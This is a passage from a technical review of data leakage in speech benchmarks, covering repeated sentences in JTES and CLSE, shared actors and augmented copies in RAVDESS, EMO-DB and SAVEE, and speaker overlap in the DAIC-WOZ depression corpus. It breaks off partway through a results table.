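The later study, *Effects of Fine-tuning HuBERT on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), also shows how much the choice of sentences matters. Kuge, Tsuge and colleagues tested their model on 400 JTES recordings with new speakers and new sentences, and broke the accuracy down by sentence length. Each emotion had one sentence at each of the same ten lengths, so each length amounts to a small test with one sentence per emotion, the same number as in Atmaja and Sasou's sentence-only test.

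| Length (characters) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 23 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 55% | 90% | 77.5% | 70% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 95% | 92.5% |

The model and the ten speakers are the same in every column, but accuracy ranges from 40% to 95%, with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Each figure comes from only 40 recordings, which alone would produce a standard deviation of six or seven points, so most of the variation comes from the sentences. Kuge and colleagues deliberately included very short ones, and accuracy might vary less with randomly chosen sentences. But even among the five longest sets, the scores differ by up to ten points, twice the gap that needs explaining.

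By the same calculation, if Atmaja and Sasou's test with new speakers and new sentences did include ten sentences per emotion, chance in the choice of sentences would move its score by about 18 ÷ √10, or roughly six points. The fall from 87.9% to 69.6% is three times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. The 64.4% figure is much less certain, because it could easily have been 50% or 80% with four other sentences. The 5.2-point gap between 64.4% and 69.6% is therefore not evidence that familiar speakers make the task harder.

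The same order appeared in all three experiments, but that doesn't rule out chance if the same few sentences were in the test set each time, because a hard sentence stays hard when the training set changes size. A better check would be to rotate the sentences so that each of the 200 is in the test set once, and see whether the gap remains.

### Results since 2025

Recent work on JTES mostly uses large pre-trained speech models, and the better-documented studies use different speakers and different sentences for training and testing. Kuge and colleagues trained on 80 speakers reading 30 sentences per emotion. They used ten other speakers and ten other sentences per emotion for validation, and a further ten of each for testing. They also matched the lengths of the test sentences across the four emotions, so that a model couldn't score higher by associating short recordings with anger, for example.

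Their model was a Japanese version of HuBERT with 12 main layers. Training only a small classifier on top of the unchanged model gave 70.0%. Retraining the last eight layers as well gave 78.5%, the best of 13 settings, while retraining only one or two layers gave a worse result than retraining none. They appear to have compared the settings on the test recordings, so the best figure is probably slightly too high. They also note that the differences among the settings with three or more retrained layers were not significant.

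Kuge and colleagues point out that 78.5% is 1.7 points above the result Atmaja and Sasou had published elsewhere for a larger HuBERT model, and 0.2 points above their result for another large model, WavLM. Scores vary so much between sentences that differences of this size mean little unless both teams tested on the same ones. A more interesting finding is that accuracy was 90.5% on sentences of 17 characters or more. Longer recordings contain more evidence of tone, so the trend is plausible, but with one sentence per emotion at each length, it is hard to separate the effect of length from that of the particular sentences. Accuracy was higher on the 11-character set than on the sets with 15, 16 and 17 characters.

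AIST, the Japanese research institute where Atmaja and Sasou did their work, has also released speech models. *The Release of Japanese Speech Foundation Models "Izanami" and "Kushinada"* (2025) reports that AIST trained both on 60,000 hours of Japanese speech and that Kushinada was better at recognising emotion. In slides on the project, AIST reports 70% on JTES for an English wav2vec 2.0 model, and says the Japanese models scored about 10 to 15 points higher than those trained on other languages. The AIST team's model card for imprt's *kushinada-hubert-base-jtes-er* lists an average accuracy of 80.1% over five test sessions, with individual sessions between 74.5% and 84.2%.

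The card gives no information on whether the test sentences also appear in training, and the 80.1% is hard to interpret without knowing this. According to the slides, the training data comes to about 11 hours, which suggests that the test sentences were held out. Holding out only a fifth of the speakers would leave nearly 19 of the 23.5 hours, whereas Kuge and colleagues' training set, which excludes the test and validation speakers and sentences, comes to 11.3 hours. AIST probably used a similar split. Its score is also close to Kuge and colleagues' 78.5% and well below the 87.9% that a much simpler model reached when the test sentences were also in its training data.

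Researchers also use JTES to train models that they test on other datasets. In *PUNSER* (2025), Hayashizaki, Nose (who helped build JTES) and colleagues trained a general emotion model on 155,583 recordings from ten datasets, including 20,000 from JTES. They split the pooled recordings at random, 90% for training and 10% for validation, so for nearly every JTES recording in the validation set, the training set contained about 90 recordings of the same sentence.

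Hayashizaki and colleagues used the validation set to decide how many layers of the underlying speech model to retrain and when to stop training. Accuracy on four emotions was 68.7% with no layers retrained, and rose to about 76% whether they retrained three, six or nine (75.9%, 76.1% and 76.0%). Some of that gain may come from memorising sentences. The final scores come from six other datasets, none of which was in the pre-training mix, so the JTES overlap can't have inflated them directly. It could only have led the researchers to choose settings, or a stopping point, that suit familiar sentences better than new ones.

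## An official speaker-independent split that repeats sentences (CLSE)

Many datasets come with an official split, which researchers tend to use without checking. CLSE (Cognitive Load with Speech and EGG) is a collection of recordings meant for teaching programs to judge from a person's voice how hard they are concentrating. Its official split puts each speaker in only one of the training, validation and test sets, but the same sentences appear in all three.

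The recordings come from 26 Australians in Sydney. In most recordings, the speaker does a reading-span task, a standard way of loading a person's memory. The speaker reads a short and possibly absurd sentence aloud, such as "I like to walk in the sky", and decides whether it is true. A letter then appears briefly on the screen, followed by the next sentence. After two to five sentences, the speaker has to recall all the letters.

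*The INTERSPEECH 2014 Computational Paralinguistics Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and colleagues, 2014) labels each clip by where its sentence came in its set, with the first sentence as low load, the second as medium, and the third, fourth and fifth as high. This makes sense because a participant has no letters to remember while reading the first sentence and up to four while reading the fifth. Each speaker contributed 75 clips of about four seconds.

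CLSE also contains two versions of the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of the letters in a word like "red" printed in blue. The Stroop clips are longer but fewer, and the reading task supplies 1,950 of the 2,418 clips.

Schuller and colleagues organised a contest on this dataset in 2014 as part of ComParE, a yearly competition in recognising people's states and traits from speech. They gave the teams 11 speakers for training and 7 for validation, and kept the labels of the 8 test speakers secret. Each team could submit test predictions five times. The organisers' system had a UAR of 61.6% over the three tasks, where guessing gives 33.3%. A group from the University of Southern California won with 68.9%, ahead of more than 30 submissions, according to ISI's *USC Viterbi Team SAILs to Fourth Straight Win* (2014). Van Segbroeck, Travadi and colleagues describe the winning system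 in *Classification of Cognitive Load from Speech using an i-vector Framework*.

### Predicting load without the audio

Ten years later, in *Beyond the Labels*, Pešán and colleagues transcribed the reading clips and converted each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar sentences. They then clustered the embeddings, so that each cluster contained the readings of one sentence.

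Searching for identical transcripts would have missed many repeats, because people stumble over words and speech-recognition software makes mistakes. The software that Van Segbroeck and colleagues used got 20.4% of words wrong in the reading task. At that rate, about four in five transcripts of a seven-word sentence would contain an error.

The clustering found only 81 distinct sentences in 1,800 clips. (The organisers report 150 more clips, which is the number two speakers produced.) Each speaker read 75 sentences, so everyone must have read nearly all 81, unless some people read the same sentence twice. A typical test sentence therefore has about ten readings in the training data, all by other people.

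To test whether the repeated sentences predict the load, Pešán and colleagues built a lookup baseline that uses no audio. For each test clip, it predicts the load level most common in the training data for that sentence's cluster. If seven of the eleven training speakers happened to read a sentence under low load, the baseline predicts "low" for every test clip of that sentence.

This rule had a UAR of 57% on the official test set. The organisers' acoustic system, which used 6,373 measurements of each recording, reached 61.5% on the reading clips. Most of the system's score could therefore have come from recognising sentences, although the comparison doesn't prove this.

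### How a sentence came to predict the load

The sentences were supposed to be random, so knowing which one a person read should not have helped predict the label. The clip counts suggest why it did. Every speaker read the same 75 of the 81 sentences, so there was little left to randomise except the order, which determines the labels.

Each speaker read 21 sets, giving 21 low-load clips, 21 medium and 33 high. If the software had reshuffled the sentences for each speaker, a given sentence would have come first in its set for about 28% of speakers, second for 28% and later for 44%. Its label for one speaker would not have helped predict its label for another, and the lookup baseline would have scored about 33% on new speakers.

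A score of 57% means different people read the same sentence at the same position much more often than chance would produce. Some of them probably read the sentences in the same order, at least for long stretches. This could happen if the experimenters reused a shuffled list, or if the software's random-number generator started from the same state in several sessions. The orders can't all have been identical, because the lookup baseline would then have scored 100%.

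A simple model gives a sense of the proportions. Suppose a share s of the test clips follows an order common in the training data, so that the rule gets them right, and the rest are in random order, so that it gets a third of them right. Then

UAR = s + (1 − s) / 3.

A UAR of 57% gives an s of about 0.36. The lookup baseline scored 79% on the validation set, which gives an s of about 0.69. It scored lower on the training data (67%), which is unusual for a rule built from the training labels. The seven validation speakers evidently followed the common order more closely than the training speakers did.

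This also means the leak was largest in the data the teams used to choose their systems. Van Segbroeck and colleagues reached 76.0% on the validation set's reading clips. Pešán and colleagues rebuilt the system, and it scored 64% on the test set's reading clips. Part of that drop may come from tuning on the validation data, but the lookup baseline also dropped, without any tuning.

### Splitting by sentence

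Pešán and colleagues then divided the clips again so that no sentence appeared in more than one part, and retested the systems. The table gives the UAR on the reading clips of each test set.

| System | Official split | Split by sentence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup baseline (no audio) | 57% | 33% | 24 |
| Winning system of 2014 | 64% | 51% | 13 |
| HuBERT | 74% | 52% | 22 |

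The lookup baseline's fall to 33% is expected, because its table has no entries for sentences that never occur in training. Its score of 33% on the new training data is harder to explain, because a link between sentence and load that carried over from one set of speakers to another should remain when the speakers are pooled. The new split may also have evened out the load levels within each sentence. The scores of the two real systems are better evidence.

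HuBERT scored ten points higher than a system from 2014 on the official split, but the two were only a point apart on new sentences, which is too small a difference to show which is better. The main advantage of large pre-trained speech models on this dataset seems to have been that they are better at recognising the words. Someone relying on the official scores would have wrongly concluded that these models had brought real progress in detecting mental load.

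The 2014 system also lost 13 points, even though it was designed for something different. It describes each recording by an i-vector, a compact summary of how the recording's sound differs from typical speech. Engineers developed i-vectors for recognising speakers. Kua, Sethu and colleagues (2014), in *The UNSW Submission to INTERSPEECH 2014 ComParE Cognitive Load Challenge*, expected i-vectors to capture the speaker's characteristics and the load, while a separate background model accounted for the speech sounds. But a four-second clip contains only a few dozen speech sounds, so the i-vector must also depend on which sounds occur in it.

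In hindsight, the winning paper contains hints of this. A classifier that used only pitch, loudness and pauses reached 88.9% and 77.8% on the validation clips of the two Stroop tasks, but only 41.7% on the reading clips. Average pitch in the reading task was 138 hertz under low load, 136 under medium and 135 under high, and loudness hardly changed either. But i-vectors built from detailed measurements of the sound reached 75.1% on the same reading clips. Van Segbroeck and colleagues attributed the weaker reading results to short clips and varied wording, and treated the wording as a nuisance. They checked whether fillers and laughter were associated with higher load, found that they weren't, and did not examine the words further.

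Careful validation would not have helped either if it only rearranged speakers. To guard against overfitting, Kua and colleagues trained on the training speakers and tested on the validation speakers, then swapped the two, and finally ran ten-fold cross-validation within the training set. The combination that did best on the official validation set scored 67.4%, 61.5% and 64.2% in the three tests. All three tests used the same 81 sentences, so the similar scores don't rule out overfitting to those sentences.

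The official scores are still in the literature. *Predicting Cognitive Load from Speech and Interaction Dynamics in Dyadic Conversations* (2026) cites both the challenge and the winning system.

### Whether familiar speakers matter

The new split also has a weakness, since its test speakers appear in the training data. Pešán and colleagues consider this harmless because every speaker went through all the load levels, so recognising a speaker does not reveal the label.

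That argument rules out the simplest shortcut, in which a program diagnoses a disease by identifying the patient. But familiar voices may still make the task easier. People differ in how they sound under strain, and a model trained on someone's clips at all three levels may learn that person's signs of it. JTES is balanced in the same way, and Atmaja and Sasou's classifier still scored 3.2 points lower when the test speakers were new.

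The 2014 entries give mixed evidence on how much knowing the speaker improves scores in CLSE. *Prediction of Cognitive Load from Speech with the VOQAL Voice Quality Toolbox* (Huckvale, 2014) compared systems that adjusted the measurements for each speaker's usual voice with systems that did not. With one typical set-up, the adjustment raised the UAR on the reading clips from 62.2% to 66.3%. A similar adjustment by Van Segbroeck and colleagues raised their scores on the Stroop tasks by 15 and 17 points but left the reading score at 74.7%. These adjustments use no labels from the test speakers, so they are only a rough substitute for training on those speakers.

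The official split repeats sentences between training and test, and the new one repeats speakers, so neither is a clean test. If familiar speakers do help, the scores of 51% and 52% are higher than the systems would get on new people reading new sentences, and the official scores were inflated by more than 13 and 22 points. If both systems lost seven points, about the effect of speaker overlap in IEMOCAP, they would still score near 45%, well above chance.

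Holding out both speakers and sentences would settle the question but shrink both the training and test sets. With 8 of the 26 speakers and a quarter of the sentences held out, about 1,010 of the 1,950 clips would remain for training and 150 for testing, and the other 790 or so would go unused. Rotating the held-out speakers and sentences would make up for the small test set, but each model would still train on only about half the data.

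### What the remaining score may mean

A UAR just above 50% may mean that load does change the voice and that the models detect it. Huckvale expects such a change because a person using working memory for letters has less left for planning speech and monitoring how it sounds, and the effort may also tighten the muscles used in speaking. Joining reading clips into blocks of four raised his score from 64.0% to 71.8%, as one would expect if each clip held a faint trace of load. But he used the official split, so the gain could also come from giving the model four chances to recognise a familiar sentence.

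A model could also be detecting a sentence's position in its set rather than strain. People may read the first sentence of each set more slowly or with a deeper breath because they are starting a new set, regardless of memory load. The labels can't separate this effect from load because they are defined by position. The position cue would be missing if someone used such a model to monitor call-centre workers, an application that Van Segbroeck and colleagues mention.

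Huckvale raises a related objection, that the labels describe how demanding the task was designed to be, not how hard each participant found it. Two letters may be a burden for one participant and trivial for another. He suggests measuring pupil size during the recordings, since pupils widen with mental effort. Even a model that detected effort perfectly would get some clips wrong under the current labels, so the labels may account for part of the gap between 52% and 100%.

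*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) tests what a classifier relies on by progressively restricting its input and checking whether it can still predict the label. It does this on clinical speech datasets, including recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, with a speaker-independent split throughout. For CLSE, a researcher could cut the clips down to the pauses between words, or remove the first half-second of each clip, where a fresh start would be easiest to hear. If the score on new sentences barely changed when only the pauses were left, the model would not depend on the voice. If the score collapsed without the first half-second, the model was probably picking out the start of a set.

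## The same actors in training and test (RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE)

In JTES and CLSE, most of the leakage came from repeated sentences, but in a random split of RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE it comes mainly from repeated actors. These three widely used corpora of acted emotion have only 24, 10 and 4 speakers. Each actor recorded dozens of clips, so a random split puts every actor in both training and test. In 2023, Antoniou and colleagues found that many recent papers still split clips this way.

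The RAVDESS actors are professionals from Toronto who speak two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door". According to *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)* (Livingstone and Russo, 2018), each actor performs both sentences in eight emotions, at two intensities (except for neutral) and in two takes. That makes 60 spoken clips per actor and 1,440 in total. A random 80:20 split puts about 48 of each actor's clips in the training set and 12 in the test set.

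*A database of German emotional speech* (Burkhardt, Paeschke and colleagues, 2005) describes EMO-DB, in which five women and five men speak ten everyday sentences that make sense in any of seven emotions. Twenty listeners judged about 800 recordings, and the public version kept the 535 in which at least 80% of listeners recognised the intended emotion. *EmoDB 2.0* (Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 3,000 studies have used EMO-DB.

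SAVEE comes from the University of Surrey's speech and vision laboratory. CVSSP's *Corpus design* describes four men, all postgraduates or researchers, who each read 120 English sentences spread across seven emotions, for a total of 480 recordings.

### Seven models under two kinds of split

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how much accuracy depends on these shared actors. They rebuilt seven models from five published papers and ran each on all three corpora under a random split and a speaker-independent split, which gives 21 pairs of scores. The random split followed the papers' usual practice. The speaker-independent split held out four actors at a time on RAVDESS and one at a time on EMO-DB and SAVEE, with a further speaker set aside for validation.

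Accuracy fell in all 21 pairs, by between 6.9 and 63.1 points. The table gives some of the results. EmoFormer is a neural network that Hasan, Nigar and colleagues trained from scratch (*EmoFormer*, 2025). Pepino and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 system (2021) keeps the large pre-trained model frozen and trains only a small classifier on its output. Model A is a network from Ahmed, Islam and colleagues' *An Ensemble 1D-CNN-LSTM-GRU Model with Data Augmentation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021). EARS, a corpus with 107 speakers, served as an extra check for EmoFormer only.

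| Corpus | Model | Random split | New speakers | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | EmoFormer | 91.5% | 55.2% | 36.3 |
| RAVDESS | Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 84.7% | 70.8% | 14.0 |
| EMO-DB | EmoFormer | 93.4% | 64.2% | 29.2 |
| EMO-DB | Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 96.8% | 89.9% | 6.9 |
| SAVEE | EmoFormer | 89.1% | 29.6% | 59.5 |
| SAVEE | Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | 84.4% | 58.8% | 25.7 |
| SAVEE | Model A | 88.1% | 25.0% | 63.1 |
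| EARS | EmoFormer | 80.4% | 49.6% | 30.9 |

The random split would lead a developer to choose the wrong model for RAVDESS. EmoFormer beats the wav2vec 2.0 system by almost seven points under that split but trails it by more than 15 on new speakers. The order also reverses on SAVEE. On EMO-DB, the wav2vec 2.0 system leads by 3.4 points under the random split and 25.7 on new speakers.

Livingstone and Russo's listeners, who heard only the voice, identified the intended emotion in 58% of the normal-intensity RAVDESS clips and 67% of the strong ones. The wav2vec 2.0 system's 70.8% on new speakers is slightly above that range and EmoFormer's 55.2% is slightly below it, but EmoFormer's 91.5% is implausibly far above it.

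The random-split runs came close to some of the published figures. Hasan and colleagues reported 83% on EARS, and the rerun got 80.4%. Ahmed and colleagues' three models averaged 91.9% on EMO-DB in the original paper and 92.2% in the rerun. The rerun of those three models scored 11 points below the published figure on RAVDESS and 6 points below on SAVEE, which Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute to settings that the original paper didn't specify.

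The drop also depends on how difficult the task is. Two of the seven models, by Li and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, originally used only four of EMO-DB's emotions. They lost 19.1 and 8.3 points with all seven emotions, but only 6.9 and 3.0 with the original four.

EMO-DB is also an easy corpus. In 2025, Burkhardt and colleagues proposed a standard split, with six speakers for training and four for testing, and tried it with a simple classifier on the output of another wav2vec 2.0 model. The classifier's UAR was 89% on the original recordings of the test speakers, and rose to 95% when the training data also included the ambiguous recordings that the old version had left out. Listeners had already removed the unclear performances from the test, which probably helps explain why the wav2vec 2.0 system lost so little on EMO-DB.

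### Recognising the actor does not reveal the emotion

Baah-Mensah and Owusu call the drop the "speaker-memorization gap" and conclude that most of the published performance comes from recognising speakers. This can't be literally true of these corpora, because every speaker performs every emotion, as in JTES. Each RAVDESS actor has four neutral clips and eight of each other emotion, so a program that identified every actor perfectly but learned nothing else would be right about 13% of the time, barely better than guessing at random among the eight emotions.

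A random split gives the model examples of how each test actor performs each emotion. Livingstone and Russo did not tell the actors how to express the emotions, so one might shout in anger while another speaks low and tense. For each angry test clip, there are seven other angry clips by the same actor, most of which will be in the training data. The model can learn that actor's version of anger, which would not help with a new speaker.

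One of the seven clips is much closer than the rest, because it is another take of the same sentence at the same intensity. The actors also recorded each emotion in one block to stay in the same state, which probably makes the two takes more alike. Under a random split, the second take is usually in the training data. Part of the drop on RAVDESS therefore comes from near-duplicates, and it would shrink if researchers kept both takes on the same side of the split, even with the same actors in training and test.

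In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on x-vectors, summaries of a voice from a network trained to tell speakers apart. On five RAVDESS emotions, x-vectors reached 87.5% in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 71.9% for wav2vec 2.0 features. Since a speaker's identity doesn't predict the emotion label, the x-vectors must also have captured how each voice changes with emotion. A classifier trained on x-vectors from EMO-DB scored only 38.5% on RAVDESS. However, that test changes the language and recording conditions as well as the speakers, and the paper doesn't mention speakers when describing its five folds, so the contrast is only suggestive.

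Repeated sentences matter less here than in JTES. Both RAVDESS sentences occur in every emotion, as do all ten in EMO-DB. In SAVEE, however, ten of the 15 sentences each man reads for an emotion such as anger or fear occur only in that emotion, so holding out a speaker still leaves sentences in the training data that predict the label. The low scores on new SAVEE speakers suggest that the models gained little from these sentences, perhaps because they had two readings of each to learn from, compared with about 90 for a JTES model.

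### Altered copies on both sides of the split

Small corpora give a neural network little to train on, so researchers often add altered copies of the recordings, which is called data augmentation. They may raise the pitch, slow the speech or add background noise, and each copy keeps its original's label. This can help a model handle variation missing from the original recordings. But researchers have to split the recordings first and copy only the training ones. If they make the copies before a random split, a test clip can be an altered version of a training clip.

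Ahmed and colleagues made three altered copies of each recording before splitting the data 80:20, which increased EMO-DB from 535 clips to 2,140 and SAVEE from 480 to 1,920. There was a 99% chance that at least one other version of a test clip was in the training data. In the weighted average, p is therefore almost 1, and the test score hardly measures performance on new recordings.

The copies were also easy to match. Ahmed and colleagues described each recording by 155 numbers, such as its average energy in various frequency bands. Stretching a recording to make it slower barely changes these averages. Their pitch shifts of 0.6 and 0.7 were probably in semitones, the default unit in their software, and 0.7 of a semitone raises frequencies by only about 4%.

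Ahmed and colleagues also reported scores without augmentation. With it, Model A's score rose from 65.9% to 92.0% on EMO-DB and from 68.0% to 92.0% on SAVEE, which they took as evidence that augmentation makes models generalise better. On CREMA-D, a corpus of 91 actors, their combined system's score rose from 68.1% to 90.5%, although they cite a human accuracy of only 40.9% for its audio.

EmoFormer appears to have had the same problem. Hasan and colleagues write that they augmented the training set, but their 2,621 training samples and 1,124 test samples add up to 3,745, exactly five times the 749 recordings they started with. They stretched each recording in two ways and shifted its pitch in two ways, so the total matches one original and four copies of every recording, including the test recordings.

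Baah-Mensah and Owusu repeated each paper's augmentation in the random-split runs. In the speaker-independent runs, they augmented only the training recordings and tested on unaltered ones. Their comparison therefore changes both the overlap in speakers and the overlap in augmented copies. They note that augmenting before the split makes the leakage worse, but they still attribute the whole gap in results to speaker overlap.

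Their results allow a rough separation, since four of the seven models used altered copies and three did not.

| Corpus | Drop without altered copies (3 models) | Drop with altered copies (4 models) |
|---|---|---|
| RAVDESS | 13.9 to 22.0 points | 36.3 to 47.8 points |
| EMO-DB | 6.9 to 19.1 points | 29.2 to 39.3 points |
| SAVEE | 21.7 to 31.4 points | 54.8 to 63.1 points |

On every corpus, each model that used copies had a larger drop than any model that didn't. The models also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copies. Three of the four models that used copies are variants of one design by Ahmed and colleagues. Among the three models that didn't use copies, the wav2vec 2.0 system benefits from pre-training, and Kumar and colleagues' model scored only 52% to 62% even under the random split, so its score had less room to fall.

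EARS provides a better test. Hasan and colleagues used seven emotions, with one recording per speaker for each. Unless the training data includes altered copies of the test clips, no training clip has the same speaker and emotion as a test clip, so matching a test clip to the most similar voice would always give the wrong answer. Under this random split, EmoFormer had an average recall of 41% without the copies and 83% with them. Recall with x-vector features rose from 22%, which is not far above the 14% expected from guessing, to 74%. A familiar voice was little help until the copies were added.

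In the audit, EmoFormer scored 49.6% on new EARS speakers when only the training clips had altered copies. This is higher than the 41% it scored with familiar speakers and no copies, so the altered copies could account for nearly all of the 31-point drop. However, augmenting the training clips may have raised the 49.6%, so there could still be a modest speaker effect. Hasan and colleagues chose EARS because they considered it suitable for speaker-independent recognition, but a test is speaker-independent only if no speaker appears in both the training and test sets.

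This explanation fits RAVDESS less well. Model A already scored 86.1% there without augmentation, and the copies raised its score only to 94.4%. In the audit, it scored 36.9% on new speakers. Most of the drop must have another cause, probably the repeated takes and the other clips by the same actor.

To separate these causes, researchers could run each model again on a random split, augmenting only the training recordings. The difference between this score and the original random-split score would measure the effect of the augmented copies. Another run that also kept the two RAVDESS takes on the same side of the split would measure the effect of the takes, and the remaining effect would be due to the speakers.

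### Too few voices to learn from in SAVEE

The largest drops are on SAVEE, where the speaker-independent split also removes much of the training data. One of the four men is the test speaker and another is the validation speaker, so the model trains on only two voices and 240 original recordings. A random 80:20 split would give it 384 recordings from all four men. It is hard to learn what anger sounds like in general from two voices, so even a model that had not relied on leakage would do badly here.

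If the random split also trained on 240 recordings, the two splits would have the same amount of training data but still differ in the variety of voices. Without this size-matched comparison, the 63.1-point drop shows that Model A can't recognise emotion in a new man's voice after training on two others, but not that 63 points of the published score came from recognising speakers.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu describe scores of 25% to 30% as close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven emotions. But 30 of each man's 120 recordings are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 25%, which is exactly what Model A scored. Model A's UAR was 21.1%, above the 14.3% that a constant answer would give, so it had learned something, though not much. The scores also vary a lot between test speakers, with standard deviations of about 9 to 12 points, and there are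 only four speakers to average over.

The wav2vec 2.0 system still reached 58.8% with the same two training voices. Baah-Mensah and Owusu suggest that its pre-training, on 960 hours of speech, may have removed traits that distinguish speakers, but caution that they tested only one such model. The x-vector results cast doubt on this explanation, because features designed to distinguish speakers also did well within a corpus. A simpler possibility is that the pre-trained model had already processed many voices, so its small classifier had less to learn from the two men in SAVEE.

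### Normalising with the test speakers' recordings

Before training, researchers usually normalise the measurements by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts loudness and pitch, for example, on a common scale. If they calculate these statistics on the whole dataset, the test recordings influence the scale. Ahmed and colleagues normalised the whole dataset before splitting it. The effect is probably small, since Roth and Sharma found that this kind of leakage barely changed scores on ordinary tabular data.

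Normalising each speaker separately can make a much bigger difference. Suppose a man's pitch averages 120 hertz over all his recordings and 150 when he is angry, while a woman's averages 210 overall and 240 when she is angry. The man's angry pitch is lower than the woman's average, so pitch alone is misleading. After subtracting each speaker's average, both angry voices are 30 hertz above normal, and a model trained on one speaker will work better on the other.

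Pepino and colleagues compared the two methods on test speakers who were absent from the training data. On RAVDESS, the wav2vec 2.0 system had an average recall of 75.7% with statistics from the training data only, and 84.3% with statistics for each speaker, including the test speakers. On IEMOCAP the gain was only 1.4 points, from 65.8% to 67.2%. They explain the difference by noting that RAVDESS has almost no variation in wording, so mostly emotion remains once the speaker's influence is reduced, whereas IEMOCAP recordings still differ in what people say.

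This method doesn't leak labels, but it assumes that other recordings of the test speaker are available, as Pepino and colleagues point out. It also benefits from the design of RAVDESS, in which every actor performs every emotion, so an actor's average falls somewhere in the middle of the emotional range. A caller to a helpline, however, may be angry throughout the call. If the woman in the example were such a caller, her average would be 240 hertz, and subtracting it would remove the rise in pitch that marks her anger.

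Baah-Mensah and Owusu treat the 84.3% as a leaked score and note that their own random-split run gave 84.7%. The two figures are close by coincidence, because the 84.3% comes from normalising unfamiliar speakers with their own recordings and the 84.7% from training on the test speakers. The 84.7% is more comparable to a separate run in which Pepino and colleagues split RAVDESS at random and normalised with training data only. That run gave 84.1%, even though it treated calm and neutral as separate classes, unlike their other runs.

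Whether normalising by speaker counts as leakage depends on the intended use. A voice assistant that has recorded its owner for months, in a range of moods, could calculate a fair average for that person, so 84.3% would be the more relevant estimate. For a system that has to judge a stranger from one sentence, 75.7% is more relevant, although it comes from a test on only two or three actors.

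## Pieces of one patient's interview on both sides (DAIC-WOZ)

In many medical datasets, recognising a speaker reveals the label, because each person has a single diagnosis. This doesn't happen in RAVDESS or EMO-DB, where every actor performs every emotion. One of these medical datasets is DAIC-WOZ (Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz), which researchers use to train programs that detect depression from speech. It contains one interview with each of 189 people, each labelled either depressed or not depressed.

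The "Wizard of Oz" in the name refers to the interviewer, an animated character called Ellie whom a researcher controlled from another room. The interviews lasted 7 to 35 minutes, according to *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020). The labels come from the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on which people score eight symptoms of depression from 0 to 3. A total of 10 or more counts as depressed, and 56 participants reached it. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) points out that these self-reported screening scores are weaker evidence than a clinician's diagnosis.

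The official split has 107 people for training, 35 for validation and 47 for testing, and nobody is in more than one set. Leakage occurs when researchers ignore this split, pool pieces of all the interviews and divide them at random. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review of 66 studies, at least six of which had the same people in training and test. Another 16 described their splits too vaguely for the reviewers to tell.

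### Why recognising the voice gives the answer

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, kept only the participants' speech and joined every five consecutive utterances into one segment. This produced 6,545 segments, about 35 per person, each carrying its speaker's label. *Significance of Speaker Embeddings and Temporal Context for Depression Detection* (2021) cuts the same interviews differently and reports 13,386 segments, but there are still only 189 people, each with one label.

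If a researcher splits the 6,545 segments at random, 80:20, a typical test segment will have about 27 other segments from the same person in the training data, all with the same label. A program that found the most similar voice in the training data and copied its label could score close to 100% without any information about depression. The walking-speed example of Saeb and colleagues involves the same shortcut.

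The program may be able to identify participants without using their voices. Each participant sat for only one interview, so anything that stayed constant during the session, such as the distance to the microphone or a hum in the room, also identifies the person. We therefore can't tell from DAIC-WOZ whether the program is recognising the speaker or the recording.

### One test set and two training sets

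Switching from a random split to a group-aware one usually changes the test samples and often the amount of training data, which made the SAVEE results hard to interpret. Yeh and colleagues held both constant. They randomly divided the participants into groups of 151 speakers (5,117 segments) and 38 speakers (1,428 segments), then split the material from each of the 38 speakers in half. One half from each speaker, 714 segments in total, formed the test set in every experiment.

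Training set A consists of the 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers, so it contains no test speakers. Training set B is the same size, but 714 of its segments come from the unused half of the test speakers' material, and the other 4,403 are drawn at random from set A. Set B therefore has about 19 segments from each test speaker, fewer than a random split of the whole corpus would put in the training set.

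The two sets have the same number of segments, but B has 189 speakers and A has 151. The extra variety might help a little, but a quarter more speakers seems unlikely to have produced the differences that followed.

The researchers tried three designs. The first puts a linear classifier on top of wav2vec 2.0, the pre-trained speech model that Pepino and colleagues also used. The second combines XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, with a set of hand-designed acoustic measurements called eGeMAPS. The third, wav2vec-SLS, uses a weighted mix of all of wav2vec's layers instead of only the final one. They built a frozen version of each design, which leaves the pre-trained model unchanged, and a fine-tuned version, which continues to train it. Each version also had a variant with adversarial training, a method for removing information about the speaker.

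The table gives the accuracy of all 12 variants. The last column shows how often a classifier correctly identified the speaker of a test segment when the model had trained on set B. Guessing among 38 speakers would be correct 2.6% of the time.

| Design | Pre-trained model | Adversarial training | New speakers (A) | Familiar speakers (B) | Difference in points | Speaker named correctly (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
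| Wav2vec, linear | Frozen | No | 54.1% | 76.8% | 22.7 | 95.9% |
| Wav2vec, linear | Frozen | Yes | 57.6% | 75.9% | 18.3 | 93.8% |
| Wav2vec, linear | Fine-tuned | No | 58.7% | 97.7% | 38.9 | 91.0% |
| Wav2vec, linear | Fine-tuned | Yes | 62.4% | 94.8% | 32.4 | 67.3% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Frozen | No | 57.3% | 62.3% | 5.0 | 8.3% |
| XLS-R with eGeMAPS | Frozen | Yes | 59.4% | 67.1% | 7.7 | 6.2% |
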